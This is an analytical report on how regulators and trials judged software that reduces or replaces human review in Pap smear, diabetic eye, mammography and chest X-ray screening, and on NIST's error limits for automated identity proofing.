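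Under the limits FDA had set, helping people read slides could save more labor than partly replacing them. Clearing a quarter of slides saves at most a quarter of first readings. In PRISMATIC, a trial that Willis and colleagues reviewed, automated assistance cut the average time per slide from 10.4 to 3.9 minutes, or by more than 60%. By 2000 AutoPap's maker, TriPath Imaging, had turned to guided reading, with a version that showed people the most suspicious areas of the slides it did not clear. The company expected this to raise a laboratory's capacity by up to 200%. Some in the industry also objected to partial replacement on principle. An executive at Neuromedical Systems, whose rival PAPNET system showed suspicious cells to a person, told The Dark Report that "a human should make the ultimate diagnosis".

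Autonomy did not bring NeoPath commercial success either. Its shares peaked at $30.50 in September 1996, the month of the panel's rejection, and stood at $4.50 in June 1999, a year after approval, according to The Seattle Times' *Neopath Being Sold To Autocyte* (1999). Later companies may have drawn a lesson from this, but that is inference, and many other things could have depressed the price.

Fear of lawsuits is another plausible reason. Titus found that large laboratories had cause to avoid publishing even good accuracy figures, because lawyers would ask about the slides the laboratories got wrong. A laboratory might find a missed cancer harder to defend if no person had looked at the slide. Easier FDA approval for assistance is a less certain reason. The Genius study was less than a tenth the size of AutoPap's, but TriPath Imaging withdrew its first US application for guided reading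 in 2005 and had to repeat the trial.

The two systems also differ less in autonomy than they seem to. When a cytotechnologist finds nothing in the 22 areas that the ThinPrep system selects, nobody has to read the rest of the slide. The ThinPrep system therefore exempts parts of nearly every slide from human reading, while AutoPap exempts whole slides. If the 22 areas don't include the only abnormal cells on a slide, the cytotechnologist may approve it without seeing them.

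## Diabetic eye screening: software that gives the result without a doctor

In 1998 the FDA let AutoPap clear a quarter of cervical smears without a human reading them. In 2018 it let IDx-DR, software now sold as LumineticsCore, give the screening result for every patient with usable eye photographs.

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In this condition, called diabetic retinopathy, the vessels may bulge, bleed or leak, and leaking fluid can make the center of the retina swell (macular edema). Diabetic retinopathy is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans, and more than 24,000 people in the country lose vision to it each year, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye exams as often as recommended,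 and that share had not risen in 15 years despite large campaigns. Primary care doctors see many of these patients but may not feel comfortable judging a retina themselves.

### From photograph to result

A clinic staff member takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks within seconds whether the images are sharp and well exposed and show the right part of the retina. If they don't pass after three attempts, the staff member widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and tries up to three more times.

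A second algorithm looks for typical signs of the disease, such as bulges in small vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. It has a separately trained detector for each sign and combines their outputs into one result, which is either positive or negative for more than mild retinopathy. Macular edema counts as more than mild. If the result is positive for either eye, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist.

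If the photographs remain unusable, the software gives no result, and the label's instructions are to retest the patient or refer them to a specialist. Passing these patients as healthy would be dangerous, because in the trial that led to authorization, ten of the 33 people without a result had more than mild disease.

### The trial

In 2017 the manufacturer, IDx, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices. None had an earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The operators, who had never photographed an eye before, received four hours of training.

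At the same visit, a certified photographer used a different camera to take better photographs for human graders. These were wide-field stereo images covering more than twice the area of retina that the software analyzed. The photographer also scanned the retina to measure its thickness. Three readers at a specialist center in Wisconsin graded the photographs without seeing the software's output, and the majority grade became the reference standard.

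IDx paid for the trial, and the trial's lead author was a director and shareholder of the company. An outside firm held the locked software and all images until the data were final, so that IDx could not adjust the program or see early results.

Of the 819 people with both a reference grade and a software result, 198 had more than mild disease. The software detected 173 of them and gave a negative result for 556 of the other 621. Partway through, the researchers began recruiting people with high blood sugar to obtain enough cases, and the main analysis corrected specificity for this. Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. The software could use the images from 96.1% of the people with a reference grade.

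An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. The researchers attribute the lower sensitivity in the clinics to the stronger reference standard, the inexperienced photographers and the less selected patients. A regulator relying on the laboratory figure would have expected the software to miss three in every 100 cases, but it missed about 13 in the clinics.

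The software caught everyone with retinopathy above the lowest grade that counted as more than mild, and 28 of the 29 people with macular edema visible in the photographs. At least 24 of the 25 people it missed therefore had retinopathy of that lowest grade.

### How a result with an interval below 85% could pass

The formal test tried to rule out the null hypothesis that the software performed below certain levels. These levels were lower than the company's stated goals.

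| | Null hypothesis | Stated goal | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Below 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | Below 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

To succeed, the trial had to rule out both null hypotheses. It did, because each interval lies entirely above the level in the first column. The goals were the alternative hypotheses, meaning the performance IDx assumed when it calculated how many people to enroll. With 149 diseased participants, software with a true sensitivity of 85% would have had at least an 85% chance of passing.

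The terms used for the goals make this difference easy to miss. The trial's report calls them "superiority endpoints", and according to Innolitics, FDA called them "performance thresholds" in its decision. The estimates exceeded the goals, but with 198 diseased participants, a sensitivity estimate of about 81% would have been enough to rule out a true sensitivity below 75%. The trial gives good evidence that sensitivity is above roughly 82%, and weaker evidence that it is above 85%.

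Forty people lacked a complete reference grade, but the missing data did not change the conclusion. If the software had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, with the lower end of the confidence interval at 76.7%.

### A fixed goal instead of a comparison with doctors

The trial did not measure eye doctors' performance. To support this choice, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* cites earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined patients directly caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged by the same grading scale. Because doctors' results vary so widely, the outcome of a direct comparison depends heavily on which doctors take part. Software that caught 60% of cases would do much better than the first two groups but worse than the third. Using a performance goal, scored against a reading center's grades, avoids this problem.

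The more important argument is that many patients never have an exam. Suppose 120 of 1,000 people with diabetes have more than mild retinopathy, and half of the 1,000 see an eye doctor. Even doctors who never missed a case would find only about 60. If the clinic photographed everyone, software that caught 75% of cases would find 90, and at the trial's sensitivity it would find 105. Patients benefit only if they keep the specialist appointment after a positive result, and some will not.

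This argument is much weaker for people who already have regular exams. For them, the relevant comparison is with the doctor they would otherwise see, and the trial cannot show that the software is as good. The three published figures come from other studies with other patients, and the trial's report gives no matching figures for false alarms. The trial could have made a direct comparison, at extra cost, by having local eye doctors examine participants at the same visit, since all of them had their pupils dilated for the reference photographs. FDA's authorization covers patients whether or not they were already having exams.

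Another weakness is that the goals depended partly on how large a trial IDx expected to run. They reflected "anticipated enrollment numbers" as well as regulatory requirements. Neither the company nor FDA derived them from an estimate of how many missed cases would be acceptable.

An eye doctor may also notice other diseases. In the trial, the software did not flag 6 of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of the 26 with possible signs of macular degeneration. It was not designed to find either, but a patient with a negative result may think their eyes are healthy.

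The FDA reasoned that because the disease progresses slowly, a later screening could catch a case the software had missed. This is plausible, but the second screening isn't independent of the first. When operators photographed 24 people ten times each, the software's result was the same all ten times for 23 of them, so if it missed someone today, it would probably miss them again tomorrow. A screening a year later helps mainly because the disease may have reached a stage that is easier to detect, and only if the patient returns.

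### FDA's conditions

IDx applied through the De Novo process, which is for new types of device with low or moderate risk and no equivalent on the market. When FDA grants such a request, it creates a category and sets special controls, which are requirements for every later device in that category. For retinal diagnostic software, a company must provide:

- software documentation based on an analysis of hazards, including cybersecurity and the minimum image quality
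- clinical data on sensitivity, specificity and the share of positive and negative results that are correct, with confidence intervals, under realistic conditions and with the variation between operators and cameras
- a training program for taking and processing images
- tests of how well people perform after that training
- a protocol that defines which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness
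- labeling that reports the study results and warns users that the software screens only for the named disease and that follow-up is critical

The special controls do not set a minimum sensitivity or specificity, and they do not require a comparison with doctors. Each company can therefore propose its own goals, and FDA decides case by case whether the results are good enough.

The limits on use closely follow the trial, so the software is not used on patients or with equipment for which the trial provides no evidence. It is for adults aged 22 or older with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinics may use it only on a doctor's order and only with one camera, the Topcon NW400. A different camera could change the color or sharpness of the images enough to alter the error rates. The trial excluded people with blurred vision, floaters or persistent vision loss, and the label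 is for patients without visual symptoms.

### Clearance by equivalence

Later products could use a shorter route called 510(k), in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

| Device and year | Compared with | Clinical evidence | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, 2018 | None (De Novo) | Trial, 900 enrolled | 87.2% (81.8–91.2) | 90.7% (88.3–92.7) |
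| IDx-DR update, 2021 | IDx-DR, 2018 | No new clinical data | – | – |
| IDx-DR v2.3, 2022 | IDx-DR, 2021 | Images from the 2017 trial | 87.7% (82.2–92.0) | 90.1% (87.4–92.3) |
| AEYE-DS, 2022 | IDx-DR, 2018 | New trial, 531 enrolled | 93.0% (83.3–97.2) | 91.4% (88.2–93.7) |
| AEYE-DS with handheld camera, 2024 | AEYE-DS, 2022 | Two new studies, 317 and 362 enrolled | 92% (79–97); 93% (80–97) | 94% (90–96); 89% (85–92) |
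| iPredict-DR, 2026 | IDx-DR, 2021 | New trial, 922 enrolled | 85.6% (80.3–89.7) | 91.8% (89.4–93.6) |

The 2021 update mainly changed the user interface, and the company submitted software and usability tests for it, according to Innolitics. The 2022 version had a new algorithm for assessing image quality. The company ran this version on the stored images from the original trial, and Innolitics lists 850 participants whose images were suitable. This design is efficient because it tests both versions on the same people against the same reference standard.

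Reusing the data has two drawbacks, however. The company had no access to the images during the original trial, but by 2022 it knew how its software had performed on them. A developer who can repeatedly test new versions on the same people may end up with one that works unusually well on those people. There is no sign that this happened here, but the safeguard against it was weaker. Stored images also can't show how operators would respond to a new quality check. The new version could analyze the final images of 95.2% of participants, compared with 96.4% for the old one, but in a clinic the operator might have retaken some of the rejected photographs.

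Eyenuk, the maker of a rival called EyeArt, used both old and new evidence for a 2023 update. According to the FDA, it reused images from 655 participants in an earlier trial and ran a new study, with 171 people in the accuracy analysis, to support an additional camera.

AEYE Health ran a new trial for AEYE-DS and set higher goals than IDx had. According to Innolitics, the goals were for the lower end of the confidence interval to reach 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. The corresponding levels for IDx-DR were 75% and 77.5%. IDx-DR would have narrowly missed AEYE's sensitivity goal, because the lower end of its interval was 81.8%. FDA allowed clinics to use AEYE-DS with four photographs per patient instead of two, even though the lower end for specificity was then 85.2%, below the goal. The company argued that the only downside was some unnecessary eye exams.

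The version for a handheld camera had less precise results, according to FDA (2024). Each study included only about 40 people with more than mild disease, so the lower ends of the confidence intervals for sensitivity were 79% and 80%, below the company's goal from two years earlier. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) published all three AEYE-DS studies together in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

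In July 2026 FDA cleared iPredict-DR, whose sensitivity of 85.6% is slightly below IDx-DR's. The difference could easily be due to chance, and it may also reflect a strict analysis that counted people with ungradable reference images as having the disease. But the summary from FDA (2026) gives no non-inferiority margin for the comparison.

The iPredict-DR decision also shows that FDA still accepts results that no doctor has reviewed and still doesn't require a comparison with doctors. FDA has kept the main limits from 2018, which restrict the software to prescription use, with a named camera, in adults without an earlier diagnosis. Training has dropped from four hours of instruction to at most half an hour of self-training.

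### Approving changes in advance

Every significant change to these products has required a new submission. An alternative is a predetermined change control plan, in which the company lists the changes it intends to make, describes how it will test each one and what result each must achieve, and assesses the risks. If FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission.

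For example, a company that plans to support a second camera could commit to testing it on 150 people with retinopathy, and to adding it only if the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity is above 80%. FDA would judge the test in advance but would not review the result before clinics began using the camera. The plan therefore has to specify the patients, the reference standard and the pass mark in enough detail that the company can't choose a convenient test later. The protocol in IDx-DR's special controls is more limited, because it only defines which changes are large enough to require a new submission.

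Makers of retinal software have made little use of these plans. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows no authorized plan for iPredict-DR, and FDA's entries for AEYE-DS in 2022 and EyeArt in 2023 show none either. AEYE Health and Eyenuk both went back to FDA to add a camera, a change that such a plan might have covered.

### Performance in use

Recent studies suggest that getting a usable photograph can be as hard as interpreting it. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (2026) compared the software with ophthalmologists' examinations. For severe retinopathy, sensitivity was 94.4% and specificity 90.5%, but only among patients whose images the software could analyze. All the figures fell when the researchers included patients with missing or unusable images. Counting these patients as errors is too harsh if the clinic refers them to a specialist, as the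 US label requires, but fair if nobody follows them up. In Germany, *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) also identified missing and poor images as a challenge for screening without eye drops.

The definition of disease can matter even more. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (2025), a review, describes a Dutch study in which specialists graded the same patients' images under two sets of criteria. IDx-DR's sensitivity for disease that needed referral was 91% under one set and 68% under the other, so it would have met a goal of 85% only under the first.

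False alarms are another burden. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026) found a high share of them in Denmark, and noted that there is no universally accepted threshold for sensitivity or specificity. If IDx-DR performed as it did in its trial and 120 of 1,000 patients had more than mild disease, a clinic would refer about 187 people, 82 of whom would not have it. That is still far fewer than if the clinic sent all 1,000 to a specialist.

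The evidence on access is more encouraging. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a randomized trial in which autonomous software raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. However, IDx-DR's US authorization doesn't cover patients under 22. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics use IDx-DR. But *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* (2025) says even the most widely used medical AI devices reach fewer than 1% of the patients who could benefit.

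Reports of harm reveal little about the miss rate. FDA's *TPLC* database page for the whole category lists one adverse event report, from 2025, involving glaucoma and raised eye pressure. A patient with a false negative result may not learn of the error for years, and may never connect it with the screening. Rechecking a sample of negative results would be a more direct way to find such errors, but the special controls don't require companies to do this.

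## Mammography: software in place of the second radiologist

The retinal software examined many patients whom no eye doctor would have seen. In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read each woman's images, so software can replace one and leave the other in place.

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast, and European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each one. If they disagree or are unsure, a consensus meeting or a third reader decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a study of 257,671 mammograms from the Region of Southern Denmark, the first reader alone caught 63.7% of cancers and the full procedure caught 73.9%, with almost the same specificity.

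This gain takes a lot of labor because cancer is rare. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one for about every 2,300 second readings. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists. Software could save most of this work if it could identify the women whose second reading would find nothing.

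### How the Swedish trial divided the reading

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested this idea at four screening sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to reading supported by a program called Transpara. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in The Lancet, reports the final results.

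Transpara scored each woman's images from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists knew the score. For scores of 8 to 10, the program also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists looked at the images without the marks first. They were instructed to recall the women in the highest 1% of scores unless the alarm was obviously false. If the program could not process an image, two radiologists read it as usual.

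Lång and colleagues published an interim safety analysis in 2023, which included 39,996 women in the software group.

| Software's score | Radiologists reading | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |
| No score | Two | 306 | 0 | 0 |

The software removed the second reader for 92% of women, so the replacement was partial. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the software group and 83,231 in the control group, a reduction of 44.3%, including readings at consensus meetings. The researchers did not measure reading time, which may have fallen by less because the images that kept two readers were the most suspicious ones.

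As a safety limit, the researchers could also stop the trial if the software group's detection rate was only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with about 5 in the existing program. This limit was loose, because at that rate screening would miss two in five of the cancers it normally found. The software group's rate was 6.1, against 5.1 in the control group, so the trial continued. The researchers also monitored how many women the radiologists recalled, since a fall could have been an earlier sign of missed cancers.

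### Interval cancers

When radiologists pass a mammogram as normal, nobody does a biopsy to check, so any cancers they missed become known only later. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years if the woman has no further screening scheduled.

MASAI's primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers. These cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening, so a program that reduces them is probably preventing harm. But the rate also includes cancers that no reader could have caught. According to Lång and colleagues, only about 20% to 30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Many of the others were invisible at the time or grew afterwards.

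Counting the cancers found at screening is much quicker, but a higher count isn't always a benefit. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding them leads to unnecessary treatment. In situ cancers have not spread into surrounding tissue, and some low-grade ones never progress. In the interim analysis, radiologists with the software found 60 in situ cancers, and those without it found 38.

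| Final results | Two radiologists | Radiologists with software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates in the table come from the trial's second interim paper, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (2025), as summarized in the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, and the false-alarm rate was the same in both groups.

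The sensitivity figures need careful interpretation because they are the share of known cancers that screening found, and the known cancers are only those found at screening plus the interval cancers. The software group had about 7.95 known cancers per 1,000 women and the control group 6.76, although random assignment should have made the true numbers similar. Some of the extra cancers would probably otherwise have appeared at a later screening, or never (overdiagnosis). Even if the interval cancer rate had not fallen, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity from about 74% to 78%. Overdiagnosis can therefore raise sensitivity, although it can't lower the interval cancer rate.

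### Passing the test without a significant difference

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with the software (rate ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), but this difference was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

The trial only had to show non-inferiority, with a margin of 20% more interval cancers. It passed because the whole confidence interval lies below 1.20. To show that the software reduced interval cancers, the whole confidence interval would have had to lie below 1. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the plausible range in absolute terms as 70 fewer to 28 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

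The trial passed narrowly and would have failed with a margin of 15%. It would also have failed if both groups had had the same rate of interval cancers, because there were so few of these cancers that the upper end of the confidence interval would have been about 1.34.

The researchers chose the margin by weighing the reading workload against the number of interval cancers. A 20% increase over the control group's rate would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. Accepting that possibility in exchange for 44% fewer readings is a value judgment, and a screening program with enough radiologists might reasonably choose a smaller margin.

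The evidence is good that AI-supported reading finds more cancers with less work, but weaker that fewer women go on to develop a cancer that screening missed. Some readers have drawn a stronger conclusion than the data support. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, acknowledges that the fall in these missed cancers was not significant but treats the results as confirming the role of AI-supported reading in future screening.

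### What MASAI did not test

A radiologist read every image in MASAI, so the trial doesn't show how well software would perform alone. Radiologists also decided whether to recall each woman. Lång and colleagues saw this as a practical way to meet legal requirements, given the uncertain status of software that reads alone.

Based on the interim figures, leaving the images that scored 1 to 7 unread would have cut the number of readings by about 81% compared with the control group, instead of 44%. Screening would have missed the six cancers that radiologists found among those 30,464 women. The researchers added this analysis afterwards, and six cases are too few for a precise miss rate. Radiologists also recalled some women because of symptoms they had reported, such as a lump. Software that scores only the images would not take those symptoms into account.

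As in the AutoPap study, the gain may have come from something other than skipping reviews. The risk scores and marks may have helped radiologists find more cancers than they missed by dropping second readings, so the trial doesn't show that a second reading of low-scoring images is useless.

The setting was also narrow. Sixteen radiologists at one center did all the reading, using one brand of X-ray machine and one program. Only the fifteen with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read alone.

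Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing software alone. Two radiologists and a program each read the same women's images, so the researchers could compare different combinations of readers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while software alone found 2% fewer, and that both results were non-inferior. But no woman in the study depended on the software alone. It served as a third reader beside the two radiologists, and a consensus conference considered the cases it flagged, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

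### Permission to sell and permission to withdraw a reader

Transpara has FDA authorization and the CE mark that a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. Neither removes a radiologist from a screening program. A device regulator judges whether a product is safe and performs as its manufacturer claims for a stated use, and a hospital can buy it and keep both radiologists. The organization that runs or oversees screening must decide separately whether women would be at least as well off with one radiologist reading each mammogram instead of two.

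This second decision can require different evidence. The UK National Screening Committee's *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* distinguishes changes that detect roughly the same range of disease from those that detect a different range, for which the committee must reassess the balance of benefits and harms. Software that mainly increases detection of in situ cancers could pass an accuracy test and still make screening worse.

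Denmark moved first, in November 2021, before any randomized trial had reported results. Its Capital Region began sending images that software rated low-risk to one radiologist instead of two. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that after AI was introduced in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and the reading workload fell by 33.5%. These results from routine practice are encouraging, but the periods before and after may have differed in other ways, such as which women attended and which radiologists read the images.

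**Sweden's** regions run screening, so the country has no single national switch to AI-supported reading. Gommers and colleagues concluded that programs may consider using the MASAI method in clinical practice. Capio S:t Göran, the Stockholm hospital where ScreenTrustCAD took place, had already replaced one of its two readers with software in 2023.

The United Kingdom still uses two readers outside research. A 2021 review for the UK National Screening Committee found the evidence "insufficient in quality and quantity" to recommend AI for reading mammograms. In 2023 the committee sponsored a new study and expected that research already under way would change its position, according to its *UK NSC sponsors new research into use of AI in breast screening* (2023).

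British researchers have now begun a much larger trial, called EDITH. It opened in Cambridgeshire in November 2026, and the health service will change its reading procedure only if the evidence shows that AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective as current practice, according to 张 (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The trial's entry in a public registry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), plans for 660,000 women at about 30 centers. It compares standard double reading with two alternatives:

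- One radiologist or other trained reader examines the images first, and software replaces the second reader.
- Software scores the images first. One person then reads those with a low score and two read those with a high score, as in MASAI.

At least one person reads every image in both alternatives. If the readers disagree or, in the second alternative, the score is very high, people make the final decision in a further review.

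To succeed, each alternative must find more cancers than double reading and lead to no more than two additional recalls per 1,000 women. The researchers count a gain of at least one cancer per 1,000 women as meaningful. They chose the recall limit in consultation with representatives of patients and the public. That limit is far stricter than the margin in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an evaluation of Google's software on British mammograms. That study compared the software with the first reader and allowed specificity to be 5% lower, or roughly 50 more false alarms per 1,000 women, although later human review would remove some.

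EDITH's main analysis will come before the researchers have counted interval cancers, which are those that appear between screenings. They will count them about three years later, in late 2031 at the earliest if recruitment ends on schedule. Britain could therefore withdraw second readers on the basis of a higher detection rate, without knowing whether interval cancers have fallen. The Swedish result helps only partly, because British women are screened every three years and Swedish women every 18 months to two years, so a missed cancer in Britain has longer to grow before the next mammogram.

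When a center joins EDITH, two people continue to read the images for a short time while the software also analyzes them, according to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026). This parallel running, in which person and machine judge the same cases before the person withdraws, is useful because software can behave differently at a new site. When researchers ran Google's software at 12 British sites, they had to adjust the threshold for flagging an image. A similar shift occurred in MASAI. The designers had calibrated Transpara to give about 10% of images the top score, but only 7% received it, so more women than expected had a single reader.

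In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes EDITH but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

European device rules have also allowed software to report some images alone. In 2022 ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received a CE mark for reporting chest X-rays without a radiologist when it classifies them as normal with high confidence. It sends all others to a radiologist, so, like AutoPap, it replaces the human reviewer only in some cases.

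Oxipit said the software had made no clinically relevant errors in pilot use. That claim is hard to interpret without knowing how many abnormal X-rays the pilots included and how carefully anyone rechecked the ones the software cleared.

A 2023 Danish study by Plesner and colleagues in the journal Radiology gives firmer evidence. They ran ChestLink on stored X-rays from 1,529 patients at four hospitals, and three chest radiologists set the reference standard. The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1% sensitivity) and 616 of the 617 with critical findings. The hospitals' original reports had identified 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones. Some of the difference may be due to radiologists leaving out minor findings that did not matter for the patient's care.

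ChestLink achieved this by clearing very few images. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, which would have saved radiologists about 8% of their reports. It also cleared ten abnormal X-rays, so about one in 13 of those it cleared was abnormal. That proportion would be lower in a clinic with healthier patients, where the software could also save more work.

In a 2020 letter to FDA, before ChestLink reached the market, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America called it premature to authorize software that interprets images without a physician. They argued that many algorithms did not work reliably across different patients, equipment and imaging methods, and they wanted more experience with supervised software first. The Danish study only partly addresses the concern about reliability, because all four of its hospitals were in one region.

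## Identity checks in the United States: error limits for fully automated proofing

The error rate of an automated identity check depends partly on what attackers do, because some applicants are impostors who choose their documents and images to get past it. Medical screening does not have this problem, because nobody is trying to deceive the software.

Remote identity proofing means confirming over a network that a person is who they claim to be, for example before they open a bank account or apply for a government benefit. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes proofing guidelines that federal agencies must follow and private companies may adopt. The current version, NIST SP 800-63A-4 from July 2025, lets software that meets fixed error limits make the whole decision in many cases.

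### The steps and the three assurance levels

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) divides proofing into three steps. In the first, resolution, the provider running the check collects one or two pieces of evidence, such as a driver's license, and enough details to single out one person. In the second, validation, the provider confirms that the evidence is genuine and compares the details with a reliable source, such as the records of the state agency that issued the license.

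The third step is verification, which establishes that the applicant is the document's rightful owner. In a typical automated check, the applicant takes a selfie and software compares it with the photo on the document. The software also tests for liveness, which means checking that the camera is pointed at a real person and not, for example, a printed picture. If the applicant passes, the provider opens an account and sends a notice to a confirmed address, which gives a victim of identity theft a chance to object.

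The guidelines define three levels of assurance. Level 1 requires one piece of evidence, and comparing faces is optional. Level 2 usually requires stronger proof that the applicant owns the evidence, and either two pieces or one with a digital signature that the provider can verify. Levels 1 and 2 both allow identity checks with no human agent at any step, whereas some European rules still call for a human operator.

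Level 3 requires a trained agent to deal directly with the applicant at a site the provider controls and collect a biometric sample such as a fingerprint or facial image. The agent can attend from elsewhere while the applicant uses a kiosk at the site.

### The error limits

NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, a chapter of the same guidelines, contains the limits for automated checks.

| Measure | What it counts | Limit |
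|---|---|---|
| False match rate | Comparisons of two different people that the software accepts as the same person | 1 in 10,000 |
| False non-match rate | Comparisons of a person with their own photo that the software rejects | 1 in 100 |
| Spoof acceptance rate | Attempts with a fake face that the system accepts | Below 7% |
| Document false acceptance rate | Forged documents that the software accepts | 10% |
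| Document false rejection rate | Genuine documents that the software rejects | 10% |
| False positive identification rate | Searches of a face database that wrongly return another person | 1 in 1,000 |

All of these are performance goals, not comparisons with human agents. NIST sets no limit on how often the liveness check may reject a genuine person.

The error limits for documents are much looser than those for faces. They follow a recommendation by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which had tested document software and advised buyers to choose systems with error rates below 10%, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The 10% limit therefore seems to reflect what a good product could achieve rather than how much fraud is tolerable.

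For fairness, performance for any demographic group must also be no more than 25% worse than for the population as a whole. Providers must consider sex, age and skin tone where these affect the results. If the software fails to match 0.6% of genuine applicants overall, it may fail to match at most 0.75% of genuine applicants in any group. Providers must use the same matching threshold for everyone.

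Because this limit is relative, it is strictest for the most accurate software. A system that rejects 100 in every 10,000 genuine applicants is allowed to reject 125 in every 10,000 from a particular group, or 25 more. A system that rejects eight in 10,000 is allowed to reject ten, or two more, so it could break the rule over a difference that affects very few applicants.

It is also hard to test whether a product meets the limit. If the true rate is 1% for everyone, showing with 95% confidence that a group's rate is below 1.25% takes at least 6,000 genuine comparisons from that group. NIST's example refers to "measured" rates, which suggests that only the estimate, not the upper end of its confidence interval, has to meet the limit. A small study could then pass or fail a product largely by chance.

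### Combining the limits

No impostor has to beat all three checks, so multiplying the limits gives a misleading estimate of how often one would succeed. If the software accepts 10% of forged documents, 7% of fake faces and one in 10,000 wrong faces, the product is about one in 1.4 million. The table shows what happens to different applicants if the software performs exactly at NIST's limits.

| Applicant | Passes document check | Passes face check | Passes both |
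|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine applicant | 90% | 99% | 89.1% |
| Impostor with a stolen document, showing their own face | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| Impostor with a stolen document and a fake of the owner's face | 90% | 7% | 6.3% |
| Impostor with a forged document that carries their own photo | 10% | 99% | 9.9% |

The strict limit on false matches only helps against the first kind of impostor. It does not stop someone who uses a forged document with their own photo, because the face matches. The details on the document must also agree with official records, and the provider must look for signs of fraud. These checks reduce the danger, but they have no comparable limits, so nobody can calculate the overall fraud rate from the guidelines.

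The limits allow up to 10.9% of genuine applicants to be rejected, not counting rejections by the liveness check. The figure can be higher at level 2, where an applicant may have to photograph two documents. If each document has a 10% chance of rejection, 19.8% of genuine applicants would be rejected.

Multiplying the error rates also assumes that the checks fail independently. The same phone usually photographs both the document and the face, so a poor camera can spoil both pictures. The Department of Homeland Security's Science and Technology Directorate (DHS S&T, 2022) warned in a presentation that parts of a system can interact and "introduce systematic errors". An impostor's skill can also link the errors. If an impostor needs both a forged document and a fake face, checks that just meet the error limits and fail independently would let 0.7% of impostors through. But up to 7% could pass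 if those who make convincing fake faces also make convincing documents.

The rates in the table also cover only one attempt. An impostor with a 9.9% chance of success would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because software will often reject the same forgery again, but an impostor can improve the forgery or go to a different provider. Repeated attempts also help genuine applicants. If 10.9% fail the first time and the second attempt is independent, only 1.2% fail both, although someone with a worn license may fail twice for the same reason.

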